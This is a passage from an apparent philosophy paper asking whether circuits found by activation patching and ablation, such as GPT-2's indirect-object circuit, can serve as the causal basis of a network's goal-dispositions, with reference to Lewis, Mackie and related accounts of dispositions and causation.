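One problem is circularity. Lewis warns against properties that are connected with the response logically instead of causally. His example is the property of being either unstruck or breaking. A glass that keeps this property when struck must break, but the property does not cause the breaking. G faces the same objection, because it is defined as the collection of weights that produce the behaviour. Saying that a network promotes O because its weights are in G therefore amounts to saying that it promotes O because it is disposed to.

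The condition w₁ + w₂ ≥ 2 is better because it describes the region without mentioning the action, and one can derive the action from it. In principle, any network has such a description, because its output is a formula in its weights. For "Dogs have fur" in Network A, the condition is a single inequality in 41 of the 73 weights and biases. But for a large network, the full formula would be as hard to understand as the network itself. A useful description of the region would have to be much simpler, and finding one would involve working out how the weights produce the behaviour, which is much the same as what researchers who look for circuits are attempting.

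The region might also be too irregular to count as one property. Ramsey and colleagues claimed that the many networks that could represent "Dogs have fur" are "a chaotically disjunctive set", with no scientifically useful feature in common that is describable in terms of units and weights. If G is like this, McKitrick's suggestion of admitting only natural properties would exclude it. One could respond by taking only the connected part of G around the network's actual weights. Two networks with the same goal might then have different bases, but this is also true of other dispositions, such as the fragility of a wine glass and of an eggshell.

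Even if these problems have answers, it is unclear whether the proposal supports the whole weight set or only part of it. If a behaviour doesn't restrict some of the weights, the region is a condition on the others. But a weight that contributes nothing useful to a behaviour might still disrupt it if the weight were very large. The region is then limited in that direction, so being in it partly consists in that weight not being too large.

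Whether this fact belongs in the causal basis depends on how one treats absences. Lewis allows negative properties into a basis because they make a causal difference. The basis is then a condition on every weight that could disrupt the behaviour, and it might cover nearly the whole set. C. B. Martin, whom Lewis quotes, held that absences are causally relevant but not causally operative. If a basis has to be operative, his view excludes limits on disruptive weights, and the basis shrinks towards the weights that help produce the behaviour.

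### Architecture, code and prompt

The whole weight set may include too much, but it also leaves out the program that combines the weights and the architecture that determines which connection each weight belongs to. Network A would give different answers if someone assigned its 73 numbers to different connections.

The rest of the basis depends on which object has the disposition. Lewis requires a basis to be intrinsic to that object. His example is Willie, a weakling and a pacifist who is dangerous to mess with only because he has a very big brother. Lewis attributes the disposition that protects Willie to the brother, because its basis is intrinsic to the brother. A file of weights is like Willie, since anything it seems disposed to do depends on something outside the file. The network, meaning the weights as arranged in an architecture, is a better candidate for the object. The architecture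 is then intrinsic to the object, and a complete basis includes it. Researchers can still treat the architecture as a background condition when they compare different weight settings, because it is the same in all of them.

The program that runs the network, often called the inference code, belongs partly to the object and partly to the circumstances. Its operations, such as multiplying by a matrix and applying a fixed function, define the architecture, so they belong to the object. The particular program and the computer it runs on belong to the circumstances, since another program that carried out the same operations would give the same outputs. Settings such as how randomly the program picks the next word from the model's probabilities also belong to the circumstances.

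A prompt, the text that a user or developer gives a language model, is also part of the circumstances, because it can change between uses while the network stays the same. This matters for goals that come from text, such as the Smallville inhabitant's goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. Lewis points out that some dispositions come in pairs. A yellow disc is disposed to cause a certain sensation in him, he is disposed to have that sensation when he sees the disc, and the system made up of man and disc is disposed to respond when its parts come together. Similarly, a language model is disposed to plan a party when its input describes that aim, and the combination of model and text file is disposed to plan one. The sentence about the party is intrinsic to the combination but not to the model.

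McKitrick rejects Lewis's claim that dispositions have to be intrinsic. Her example is vulnerability, which an object can lose without changing in itself if someone builds a fortress around it. On her view, one could say that the model itself is disposed to plan the party while the file is in place and loses this disposition when someone deletes the sentence. Both views place part of what grounds the goal outside the weights.

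## How ablation and patching identify a circuit, and what they hold fixed

One can work out by hand which weights are idle for a given answer in a network of 73 numbers, but not in a language model with millions or billions of weights. Researchers instead interfere with the larger network while it runs, mainly through activation patching and ablation. They change what some components contribute, leave the others alone, and compare the output with the intact network's. Each test also puts the rest of the network in a particular state, which can affect the result.

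### Patching in two directions

Activation patching needs two inputs that are alike except in the detail that decides the output. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". GPT-2 small, the smallest version of a 2019 language model, usually gives a higher score to "Mary" than to "John" as the next word. For the other input, they used the same sentence with three unrelated names, which left no single plausible recipient. They measured the logit difference, the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John".

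A patching experiment has three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the original sentence and the researcher stores its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the model processes the altered sentence and the researcher stores those activations as well.
3. In the patched run, the model processes one of the two sentences again, but the researcher overwrites the activation of a chosen component with the one from the other run. Later components then compute as usual from whatever reaches them.

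Patching can go in either direction. In denoising, researchers run the model on the corrupted sentence but give one component its activation from the clean run. If the model now gives Mary the higher probability, they usually read the component as sufficient for the behaviour. In noising, they run the model on the clean sentence but give the component its activation from the corrupted run. If Mary no longer has the higher probability, they read the component as necessary.

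The two directions can give different results. If either of two attention heads can supply the answer, restoring one brings the behaviour back, but corrupting one does not stop it, because the other still works. If both heads have to work, corrupting either one stops the behaviour, and restoring only one does not bring it back.

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) compared the two directions for all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of sentences. Restoring one head, which copies names to the output, in the corrupted run raised the logit difference by 2.58, more than restoring any other head. Corrupting that head in the clean run lowered the difference by only 0.29, which ranked it twelfth. Heads that help to detect the repeated name showed the opposite pattern. Corrupting them lowered the difference considerably, but restoring one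 of them alone had almost no effect. Their signal helps later heads avoid the repeated name, but the corrupted sentence usually contains neither Mary nor John for those heads to choose between.

The gap between the two results has an exact expression. Let Y(i, j) be the logit difference when the model processes sentence i but the component has its activation from sentence j, and let c and r stand for the clean and corrupted sentences. Restoring the component changes the output by Y(r, c) − Y(r, r), and corrupting it costs Y(c, c) − Y(c, r). Subtracting the first from the second gives

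Y(c, c) − Y(c, r) − Y(r, c) + Y(r, r),

which Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the interaction between the component and the rest of the network. It is zero if the two simply add their effects. For the name-copying head it is −2.28, almost as large as the head's effect when restored. So the score that patching assigns to a component partly describes the other components.

The interaction also depends on how much the two sentences differ. When the corrupted sentence only swapped the two names, patching in either direction ranked the heads of GPT-2 small in nearly the same order (rank correlation 0.92). The correlation was 0.51 with three new names, and 0.15 in the larger GPT-2 medium.

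### Ablating the circuit and ablating everything else

To ablate a component, a researcher replaces its activation with something else. The simplest replacement is zero. Wang and colleagues object that zero is arbitrary, since later components may rely on the average activation as a constant, and they found that zeros gave noisy results. They instead used the component's average activation over many inputs, a method called mean ablation. This removes whatever varies between those inputs and keeps what they share. A third method, resample ablation, uses the activation from one other input, so in a clean run it is the same as noising.

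These tests usually change activations, although a network's standing dispositions rest on its weights. For a single component, Khemais (2026) proves in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* that removing all or part of the component's output by overwriting its activation has exactly the same effect on the rest of the network, for a given input, as removing it by editing the component's output weights.

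A researcher can test a proposed circuit by changing either the circuit itself or everything outside it. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) sets out the four possible tests with clean and corrupted activations. The last column shows what passing each test would naturally be taken to mean.

| Input | Components changed | New activations | Result if the circuit passes | Read as |
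|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Circuit | Corrupted | Behaviour stops | Necessity |
| Corrupted | Circuit | Clean | Behaviour appears | Sufficiency |
| Clean | Everything else | Corrupted | Behaviour continues | Sufficiency |
| Corrupted | Everything else | Clean | Behaviour stays absent | Necessity |

Most claims that a circuit is sufficient rest on ablating everything else while the model processes a clean input. Researchers then calculate the circuit's faithfulness, meaning how closely its output matches the full model's. Let d(M) be the full model's average logit difference, and d(C) the average when only the circuit C runs normally. A common formula is

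faithfulness = 100% × d(C) / d(M).

A score of 100% means the averages match. Some papers instead report the gap between d(M) and d(C), where a lower number is better.

The simple ratio has a weakness. Even with every component ablated, the network may still have some preference for the right answer, and the ratio credits the circuit with it. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, use a normalised version that subtracts this remainder:

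F = (d(C) − d(∅)) / (d(M) − d(∅)),

where d(∅) is the average logit difference with an empty circuit. F is 0 for a circuit that adds nothing and 1 for one that matches the full model on average. It can exceed 1, because the ablated components may include some that work against the right answer.

### The indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues' circuit for the Mary and John sentences has become the standard test case for these methods. They called the task indirect object identification, since Mary is the indirect object of "gave". Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

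They worked backwards from the output using path patching, which changes what a head sends along chosen routes without changing what it sends elsewhere. They began with the direct routes from each head to the output. Corrupting these routes for three late heads greatly reduced the logit difference. These "name mover" heads attend mostly to Mary and copy the name they attend to. Two other heads instead lowered the score of the right name.

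Wang and colleagues next asked why the name movers attend to Mary and not to John. They corrupted the routes into the part of a name mover that determines where it attends, and found four earlier heads that direct its attention away from John. They then traced the inputs of those four heads and found other heads that detect that John has already occurred. Together the heads find the names, discount the one that occurs twice, and output the other.

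The final circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven groups. Each head belongs to the circuit only at certain positions in the sentence, so the circuit contains just 1.1% of all head-position pairs. To test it, Wang and colleagues replaced the activations of all the other pairs with averages from sentences with three different names. They took each average over sentences with the same grammatical pattern, so it could still carry information about where a name was due, but not which name or whether one had occurred twice. The logit difference fell by 0.46, so the circuit's faithfulness is 87%.

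Some evidence also suggests that the procedure is right. If the model discounts repeated names, repeating Mary's name should make it prefer the wrong name more often. Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last clause, and the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% before. When the added sentence repeated John's name instead, the error rate was 0.4%. They admit that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit.

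A good faithfulness score did not show that they had found every head the model uses. When they knocked out all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. They added eight of these "backup" heads to the circuit. They suspect the backups exist because GPT-2 was trained with dropout, which switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them.

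The backups led them to a stricter test, called completeness. If a circuit includes everything the model uses, knocking out the same heads in the circuit and in the full model should affect both alike. This held when they chose the heads at random or removed a whole group. But when they searched for heads that would make the two differ, they found sets that opened a gap of up to 3.09 in the logit difference, nearly as large as the model's entire preference for the right name. Their circuit was also no more faithful than a smaller one that left out the backup heads and the two heads that oppose the right name. The smaller circuit's logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, although knocking out random heads easily showed that it was incomplete.

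### Two senses of "held fixed"

Researchers often say they hold the rest of the network fixed during a test. They may mean that its weights stay the same while it keeps computing, or that they freeze its activations so that nothing earlier in the network can affect them.

A network of two parts shows how the result of patching can depend on what is held fixed. Part U adds s to a total. Part V reads the amount U added and adds the same amount. The network acts if the total is at least 2, so it acts when s = 1 and not when s = 0. Suppose a researcher patches U's activation from the s = 1 run into the s = 0 run. V keeps its weights but computes from its new input, so it also adds 1 and the network acts. Now suppose the researcher runs the network with s = 1 but freezes V's contribution at 0, its value when s = 0. The total is only 1, and the network does not act. U is therefore sufficient for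 the action only if V can respond to U's output.

The same thing happens in transformers. Miller and colleagues point out that when researchers patch the circuit's clean activations into a corrupted run, the clean information can spread through connections outside the circuit. If they also freeze everything outside the circuit at its corrupted values, clean information can travel only through the circuit. Both count as tests of sufficiency, but a circuit can pass the first by triggering the right activity outside it.

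The backup heads could take over in GPT-2 small because they kept computing after the name movers were ablated. If Wang and colleagues had frozen the backup heads at their normal activations, they could not have compensated, and the name movers would have looked more important.

A test can also hold some components fixed and let others vary. For the 87% result, Wang and colleagues froze the heads outside the circuit at averages, but the MLP blocks and the normalisation steps, which rescale the residual stream, kept computing from whatever reached them. None of the main experiments intervened on these components. In preliminary tests, removing any one MLP block except the first left the model performing well, but removing all of them after the first left it unable to do the task. The circuit's score therefore reflects the 26 heads together with working MLP blocks.

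Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that the effect of the heads outside the circuit also depends on what the circuit is doing. When the circuit's 26 heads ran normally, replacing the activations of the other 118 with corrupted ones lowered the logit difference by 1.44, so the outside heads had been helping the model. When the 26 had already received corrupted activations, the same replacement raised the logit difference by 1.08, so the outside heads had been pushing the model towards the wrong name.

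Attribution graphs, a more recent way of tracing a model's computation, hold different things fixed. Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced them in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). They train a substitute for the model's MLP blocks, built from many features, only a few of which are active at a time and many of which have a recognisable meaning. For a given prompt, they freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on the others, and the scaling factors in the normalisation steps. They also add error terms to make up the difference between the substitute's output and the real MLP output. With all this fixed, one feature's effect on another's input is linear, so the graph can show how much each feature contributes.

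The frozen attention patterns limit what an attribution graph can explain. In the indirect-object circuit, several heads work by changing where the name movers attend. A graph that takes the name movers' attention as given could show that they copied Mary's name, but not why they attended to Mary. The error terms also contribute to the output, and features don't explain them. An attribution graph therefore explains the model's output on only one prompt, given the attention patterns, scaling factors and errors that occurred on that prompt.

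### The four-part network under averaging and patching

The four-part network from earlier shows how one part can pass some of these tests and fail others. Parts A and C each add s, B always adds 1, D subtracts s, and the network acts if the total is at least 2. If s = 0 and s = 1 are equally common, the average contributions are 0.5 from A, 1 from B, 0.5 from C and −0.5 from D.

The table gives the total in five tests of each part.

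| Test | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s = 1, other parts at zero | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| s = 1, other parts at their averages | 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 1 |
| s = 0, this part patched from s = 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| s = 1, this part patched from s = 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| s = 1, this part at zero | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

A is sufficient for the action when the other parts are held at their averages, since the total is 1 + 1 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 2, but not when they are set to zero. In that setting of averages, A also reproduces the network's response to both stimuli, because the total falls to 1 when s = 0. Patching A from the s = 1 run into the s = 0 run makes the network act, and patching it the other way stops the action. C gives the same results, so a researcher who used averages and patching could name either part alone as the circuit.

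A passes these tests because B still adds 1 in all of them. B contributes the same amount on every input, so its average and any value patched in from another run both equal its normal contribution. Patching therefore never detects B in either direction. But if a researcher sets B to zero when s = 1, the total falls to 1 and the network stops acting.

The faithfulness score also needs normalising because the total is 1.5 even for an empty circuit, where all four parts are at their averages. Dividing that by the intact network's total of 2 would give the empty circuit a score of 75%. The normalised formula gives it 0, and gives A a score of (2 − 1.5) / (2 − 1.5) = 1. A and C together score 2, because D no longer cancels one of them.

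A goal-disposition could depend on a part like B. Suppose a network promotes the same outcome in all the circumstances a researcher studies, and one component contributes a constant push towards that outcome. The researcher would miss this contribution by patching activations between those circumstances, or by replacing activations with their averages across those circumstances. To find it, the researcher would need to set the component's activations to zero, or compare these circumstances with others in which the network does not pursue the outcome. For example, patching between a maze with cheese on the left and one with cheese on the right might reveal what makes a network turn left, but not what makes it go after cheese.

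### How scores change with the test

Miller and colleagues examined seven earlier studies and found that no two tested their circuits in exactly the same way. Among other differences, the studies varied in what they replaced activations with, whether they distinguished between positions in the text, and whether they changed the circuit or the rest of the network. Miller and colleagues then varied some of these choices for the indirect-object circuit.

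Faithfulness was lower with resample ablation than with mean ablation, and lower when ablating at every position than at only the specified ones. Testing connections instead of whole components raised the scores. They thought testing connections at specific positions most closely matched Wang and colleagues' claims about the circuit, and this test gave a median faithfulness well over 100%. The score also rose with the number of sentences in the average, and it depended on whether they averaged the logit differences before or after calculating the percentages.

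Scores for individual sentences varied widely even with the same method. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. A circuit can therefore match the model's average while overshooting on some sentences and falling short on others.

Miller and colleagues think that in many cases no ablation method is clearly correct, because different ablations require the circuit to perform different tasks. Their clearest evidence comes from a tiny transformer whose weights were compiled from a known program. At each position in a string, the transformer outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries information about the positions of the characters, which is the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the circuit has to include the connection, whereas resample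 ablation replaces the information with an identical copy, so the circuit can leave the connection out.

This connection is the counterpart of B in the four-part network. An earlier study assessed three automatic search methods that used or approximated resample ablation, but it treated the zero-ablation circuit as the correct answer. All three methods seemed to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues used the resample-ablation circuit as the correct answer instead, and had all the methods test connections, all three recovered it perfectly. For the Mary and John sentences, they similarly say that zero ablation suits finding a circuit that includes whatever makes the model output a name at all, while mean ablation finds the circuit that picks the right name once the model is going to output one.

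More recently, Zhang and colleagues confirmed that the scores depend on the method. They retested the 26 heads with the normalised formula and found a faithfulness of 0.956 with averages, 0.644 with resampling, and 0.906 with constants optimised to make the circuit's output resemble the model's. They also found a problem that the scores do not reveal. With averages, the circuit chose the same name as GPT-2 small in 99.5% of the cases that the model got right, but in only 15.2% of those it got wrong. Since there were only two names to choose from, the circuit answered the other 84.8% of those cases correctly, and so performs the task better than the model whose behaviour it is supposed to explain.

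The heads outside the circuit seem to cause many of the model's errors that the circuit fails to reproduce. In a separate test on 26,000 new sentences, Zhang and colleagues made 63 additions to the circuit, each restoring an omitted head at a particular position. The share of errors that the circuit reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while its agreement with the model's correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. Adding the same number of heads at random did less well.

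Errors might be harder to reproduce simply because they are close calls, which a small disturbance can tip either way. When Zhang and colleagues compared errors with correct answers that were equally close, the gap shrank in several tests on multiple-choice science questions but remained in all their tests on the Mary and John sentences. Not every circuit showed this gap. One automatically discovered circuit for completing code documentation reproduced 69.4% of the model's errors and 65.6% of its correct answers when the rest of the model was at its averages, so it did not favour correct answers, though it reproduced neither very well.

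### Formal tests of published circuits

A faithfulness score doesn't come with a standard for what counts as a good score. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, addressed this by turning three ideals into statistical tests. The circuit and the full model should be equally likely to outperform each other on a random input. Once the circuit is knocked out, the remaining network's performance should be unrelated to the full model's. Each connection in the circuit should make more difference than one added at random.

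Two of the six circuits tested came from compiled programs and were therefore known in advance. Both passed all three tests. Researchers had discovered the other four in trained transformers, and none of them was equivalent to its full model.

| Circuit | Equivalent to the full model | Nothing relevant left after removal | No unnecessary connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
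| Induction (continuing a repeated sequence) | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring (completing code documentation) | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than (choosing a later year) | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The circuits that passed at least one test came from very small transformers, whereas the indirect-object and greater-than circuits came from GPT-2 small. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the connections in the indirect-object circuit and about half of those in the greater-than circuit with little effect on faithfulness.

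These standards are demanding, so Shi and colleagues also compared the circuits with random ones. In their "sufficiency" test, a circuit passes if it is more faithful than at least 90% of random circuits of a chosen size. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits, though small, passed even when the random circuits contained 90% of the full model's connections. Passing shows only that a circuit is more faithful than most random circuits of that size, which is a weaker claim than that the behaviour occurs whenever the circuit runs.

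The test for necessity compared knocking out each discovered circuit with knocking out random circuits of the same size from the rest of the model. Knocking out the discovered circuit did more damage in all four cases. This is good evidence that the discovered circuits play a causal role, even though they fall short of the ideals.

In one puzzling result, knocking out the entire model with resample ablation did less damage to performance on the indirect-object and greater-than tasks than knocking out only the circuit. This did not happen with zero ablation. Shi and colleagues concluded that knock-out damage alone is not enough to judge a circuit, especially with resampling.

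Vaidyanathan and colleagues have since found a similar effect in the indirect-object circuit. Corrupting all 144 of the model's heads lowered the logit difference by 3.68, but corrupting only the 26 in the circuit lowered it by about 4.8. They explain this by saying that the other 118 heads push the model towards the wrong name when the circuit is not working, so corrupting them too reduces the damage. Knocking out the circuit therefore measures both the loss of its contribution and the effect of the remaining heads in its absence.

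### Why patching and ablation disagree

Khemais proves that the two techniques would measure different things even in a network whose components did not affect one another. In his idealised model, each component i makes a contribution to a single number, and the sign of that number determines the answer:

s(x) = s₀(x) + β₁α₁(x) + … + βₖαₖ(x).

Here αᵢ(x) is how active the component is on input x, βᵢ is how much each unit of activity moves the result, and s₀(x) covers everything else. Suppose a researcher takes the activation from a donor input and puts it into the run on a receiver input. The component's old contribution disappears and its new one takes its place, so patching changes the result by

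βᵢ(αᵢ(donor) − αᵢ(receiver)).

Ablating the component in the receiver run removes the old contribution and puts nothing in its place, which changes the result by

−βᵢαᵢ(receiver).

Patching measures the difference between a component's activity on two inputs, while ablation measures its level of activity on one of them, the receiver. Either measurement can be large when the other is small. A component might be very active on both inputs by almost the same amount, or nearly inactive on the receiver and very active on the other input.

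Khemais uses this to construct a case in which patching any one component changes the answer but ablating any one does not. The smallest version has two components, each contributing −½ on the receiver and 1 on the donor. If nothing else affects the answer, the receiver's total is −1. Patching one component makes the total 1 − ½ = ½, which changes its sign and therefore the answer. Ablating one makes the total −½, so the answer stays the same. On the usual reading, each component is sufficient to change the answer, and neither is necessary for the original one.

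Part B in the four-part network is the reverse case. Its contrast is 0, so patching it has no effect, but its level is 1, so setting it to zero stops the action. Mean ablation is like patching because it replaces a component's activity with the average and so measures the contrast between the average and the receiver. It therefore doesn't detect a contribution that never varies.

The theorem simplifies by assuming that contributions add up and that removing one component leaves the others unchanged. Real transformers violate the second assumption, since removing an attention head changes what the next MLP block receives. Khemais examined 39 combinations of ablated components in five small transformers and found that the idealised model predicted the networks' answers less well as the interaction between components grew (rank correlation −0.83). This interaction adds to the disagreement between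 patching and ablation, but the two would still disagree without it.

Khemais also found the disagreement in a small transformer he trained to look up values in a list. Queries came in two formats. Patching one MLP block's output from a query in one format into a query in the other changed the model's answer 85% of the time. When he ablated the weights that produce this output, the model still answered 57% of the receiving queries correctly. The block's output was usually enough to change the answer, but the model could often answer correctly without it.

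Khemais's second paper, *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026), tested a larger model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on five pairs of sentences like the one about Mary and John. For each pair, he used patching to select six components. Patching these six restored at least 96% of the clean result in four pairs and 67% in the fifth. He then set the same components to zero and compared the size of the effect with that of patching, on a scale where 1 is the full effect. The two differed in every pair, by 0.22 to 0.85.

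Khemais calls the overall results mixed, and his theorem does not predict how large these differences should be. The largest came from a pair of sentences about Anna and Mike. Patching the six components fully restored the clean result, but setting all six to zero still left 76% of the model's original difference between the two sentences.

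## Whether a circuit meets the sufficiency condition

A circuit can reproduce a behaviour when the rest of the network is in one state and fail to do so when the rest is in another. This suggests an argument that such a circuit cannot be what a disposition rests on:

1. A causal basis, together with the stimulus, is sufficient for the manifestation.
2. A circuit, together with the stimulus, is sufficient only when the rest of the network is in certain settings.
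3. The rest belongs to the network and not to the circumstances.
4. A circuit is therefore not the causal basis.

The third step rules out preserving the circuit's sufficiency by adding "the rest of the network does not interfere" to the stimulus. Lewis made a similar move for a glass, adding the absence of packing material to the stimulus so that the glass's bonding remained sufficient. But packing is outside the glass, while the rest of a network is as much inside it as the circuit is, so the added condition describes the network itself. Lewis's demand that a basis omit no intrinsic property that the manifestation requires also supports including this condition in the basis.

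Whether a circuit works can depend heavily on the rest of the network. In *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, Faumi (2026) removed 30% of the MLP neurons in GPT-2, choosing them by the size of their weights. All 26 heads of the Mary and John circuit remained, but the name movers now lowered the score of the right name, and the model preferred that name in only 17.7% of cases, compared with about half for guessing. The pruning had not simply destroyed the model's general ability to predict text. Its perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, was 74.6, compared with 140.1 after removing attention heads at random.

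### Causes within a field

Mackie's account of causes casts doubt on the demand for sufficiency. Mackie calls the short-circuit that starts a house fire an "inus condition": an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient. The fire occurs exactly when A and X occur together or Y occurs. A is the short-circuit, X is whatever else it needs to start the fire, such as inflammable material, and Y covers all the other ways a fire could start. Neither A nor X is enough alone. If A stands for the 26 heads, X for suitable activity in the rest of GPT-2, and Y for any other mechanism that would favour "Mary", the heads are a cause of the answer without being sufficient for it.

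A defender of the argument can accept this and reply that a causal basis has to be more than a cause. But Mackie also holds that causal claims are relative to a "causal field", the range of cases within which someone is looking for a cause. A virus may be the cause of influenza if the field is human beings in general, but if the field is people already exposed to the virus, it cannot explain why only some fall ill, because it is present in every case.

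Sufficiency is relative to a field too. No ordinary condition is sufficient for a house fire without qualification, since a nuclear explosion might destroy the earth just after the short-circuit. Mackie answers that such an explosion falls outside the field.

The bonding in a glass is likewise sufficient only relative to a field of glasses at ordinary temperatures. A circuit can also be sufficient relative to a field in which the rest of the network is in certain settings, and the argument then fails.

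Mackie's account also limits what one can claim for the circuit. He thinks it is generally arbitrary whether a feature counts as part of the field or as a possible cause, but it cannot be both at once. Wang and colleagues kept GPT-2's MLP blocks running in their main experiments, which makes working MLP blocks part of the field, so their results cannot rule out these blocks as causes of the answer. The field also has to include the case one wants to explain. Replacing everything outside a circuit with averages establishes that the circuit is sufficient in a field of partly averaged networks, which does not include the intact network.

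A similar reply uses Shoemaker's distinction between core realizations, which do not guarantee a property by themselves, and total realizations, which do. One could call the circuit the core basis of a disposition and the whole weight set its total basis. This describes the situation well, but it means that the circuit alone does not meet the 1982 definition. A core realization also has to play a crucial causal role in the actual system, so a circuit would not qualify just by succeeding in isolation.

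One definition in neuroscience makes sufficiency depend on conditions. Chalmers (2000), in *What is a Neural Correlate of Consciousness?*, defines a neural correlate of consciousness as a minimal neural system whose states are sufficient, "under conditions C", for the corresponding states of consciousness. Fink (2016), in *A Deeper Look at the "Neural Correlate of Consciousness"*, calls this definition widely accepted but thinks it may be unsatisfactory.

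An experiment that Chalmers discusses illustrates the role of C. Logothetis and colleagues showed a monkey a horizontal pattern in one eye and a vertical pattern in the other. People shown two patterns this way usually see them alternate. The monkey pressed bars to indicate which pattern it saw. In the primary visual cortex, many cells for each pattern fired whichever one the monkey reported. In the inferior temporal cortex, further along the visual pathway, almost all the cells for the reported pattern fired and almost none of the cells for the other pattern did.

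This makes the inferior temporal cortex a natural candidate for the correlate of what the monkey sees, but it gives no reason to think that the same tissue, kept alive in a dish, would see anything. The clause about conditions C lets us assume the rest of the brain is working, even though it is as internal to the monkey as the rest of a network is to the network. A correlate need not be a causal basis, but the definition shows that sufficiency can reasonably be defined relative to internal conditions.

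The notion is also incomplete until someone specifies C. C has to let the rest of the brain vary, just as the range of settings for a network has to let the rest of the network vary. Otherwise, any system would count as sufficient.

### Is the rest like oxygen?

A critic could object that the rest of a network is not a background condition in the way that oxygen is for a fire. Oxygen is much the same everywhere and has no special connection with the wiring that short-circuits. But training adjusts the rest of the network together with the circuit, and the result differs between networks.

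The common origin shows little by itself. The heart and lungs develop together and depend on each other, but a physiologist can still take working lungs for granted when asking how the heart affects blood pressure. A causal field also doesn't have to be universal. In Mackie's fire example, the field is the history of one house, including some of its relatively permanent features.

Joint training does make a circuit less portable than a short-circuit. A short-circuit could start a fire in almost any house if something inflammable were nearby. A name mover head depends on other components to represent names in a form it can use, and on the final matrix to convert its output into the right word. If someone copied the 26 heads into another network with the same architecture but different training, the heads would probably not pick out Mary. They are therefore sufficient only within a narrow field.

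The differences between networks matter more, because the cause depends on which networks we compare. The 26 heads explain why intact GPT-2 behaves differently from a copy in which they have been silenced. They cannot explain why it behaves differently from Faumi's pruned version, because both models contain them. That difference is due to the neurons missing from the pruned version. The critic is therefore right about why one network has a disposition that another with the same circuit lacks, but the objection has less force when we ask which part of a given network makes it respond to the names as it does.

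### Giving the disposition to the circuit

One could also resist the argument by denying that the network is what has the disposition. If the circuit has it instead, the rest of the network is part of the circuit's surroundings, as packing is part of a glass's surroundings. The settings of the rest of the network can then count as part of the circumstances, and the circuit is sufficient when those circumstances are right.

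However, this changes the disposition. The stimulus for the circuit of 26 heads is the set of vectors it receives from other components, and its manifestation is the set of vectors it adds to the residual stream. Other components have to turn the sentence into suitable vectors and turn the circuit's output into a word. The circuit may therefore be disposed to add a vector that favours one name, but only the network is disposed to answer "Mary".

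A network also doesn't necessarily have a goal just because a circuit inside it has a matching disposition. A network of only A, B and D from the four-part example does not act when s = 1, even though A and B would act without D.

The circuit's disposition contributes to a goal-disposition of the network only if the rest of the network supplies the right inputs and does not cancel the circuit's output. Attributing the disposition to the circuit instead of the network therefore does not settle what grounds the network's own disposition.

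### The circuit plus a range

A candidate between the circuit alone and the whole weight set is the circuit together with the fact that the rest of the network lies within a certain range.

Let K be the circuit and R a range of settings for the rest of the network, and suppose that K is sufficient for the behaviour relative to R. Then the complex property of having K running normally and the rest set within R is sufficient, because any network with this property produces the behaviour when given the stimulus. This property belongs to the network and not to its surroundings. It is also less than the total basis, because the weights outside K could have many different values while the rest stays within R.

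In the four-part network, A and B add 2 when s = 1, so the network acts as long as the remaining parts add at least 0. In the intact network, C and D add 1 − 1 = 0, so this condition holds. The pair {A, B} seemed a poor explanation of the action earlier because the test switched D off, whereas D is running in the intact network. The condition that the remaining parts add at least 0 covers both cases.

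Other choices of K also give a sufficient complex, as the table shows for s = 1.

| Circuit K | Total from K | What the rest has to add | What the rest adds in the intact network |
|---|---|---|---|
| B and D | 0 | At least 2 | 2 |
| A | 1 | At least 1 | 1 |
| A and B | 2 | At least 0 | 0 |
| A, B and C | 3 | At least −1 | −1 |

The range R therefore has to limit how much the rest of the network can contribute to the action. If the circuit is {B, D}, a rest that adds 2 would produce the action without it. Mackie's definition excludes this case because it requires that the other factors, X, not be sufficient by themselves. It still allows A alone, although the rest then has to supply half of the required total. A stricter rule would require R to include the setting in which the rest adds nothing. This rules out A alone but allows {A, B} and {A, B, C}. The larger circuit works in a wider range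 of settings because it can produce the action even when the rest opposes the action to some extent, so shortening the description of the circuit requires saying more about the rest.

Strevens (2007), in *Mackie Remixed*, offers a way to decide whether the range is part of the basis or only a background condition. He defends Mackie's idea that a cause is a non-redundant part of a sufficient condition, where removing a factor from the condition means leaving it unspecified, not denying it. In his example, a prince breaks a jar by throwing a cannonball at it. If a list of the conditions leaves gravity unspecified, gravity might be so strong that the ball hits the ground first. The list then no longer guarantees that the jar breaks, so gravity is one of the causes.

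By this standard, the range belongs in the basis. A description of GPT-2 that mentions only the 26 heads leaves open whether 30% of the neurons are missing, as in Faumi's experiment, and so does not guarantee the right answer. The range is unlike the billiard ball's redness, which one can leave out without losing the guarantee. On Martin's view, though, the absence of interference is causally relevant but not operative, so someone who agrees with him would have to say that the whole complex is sufficient but only part of it is operative.

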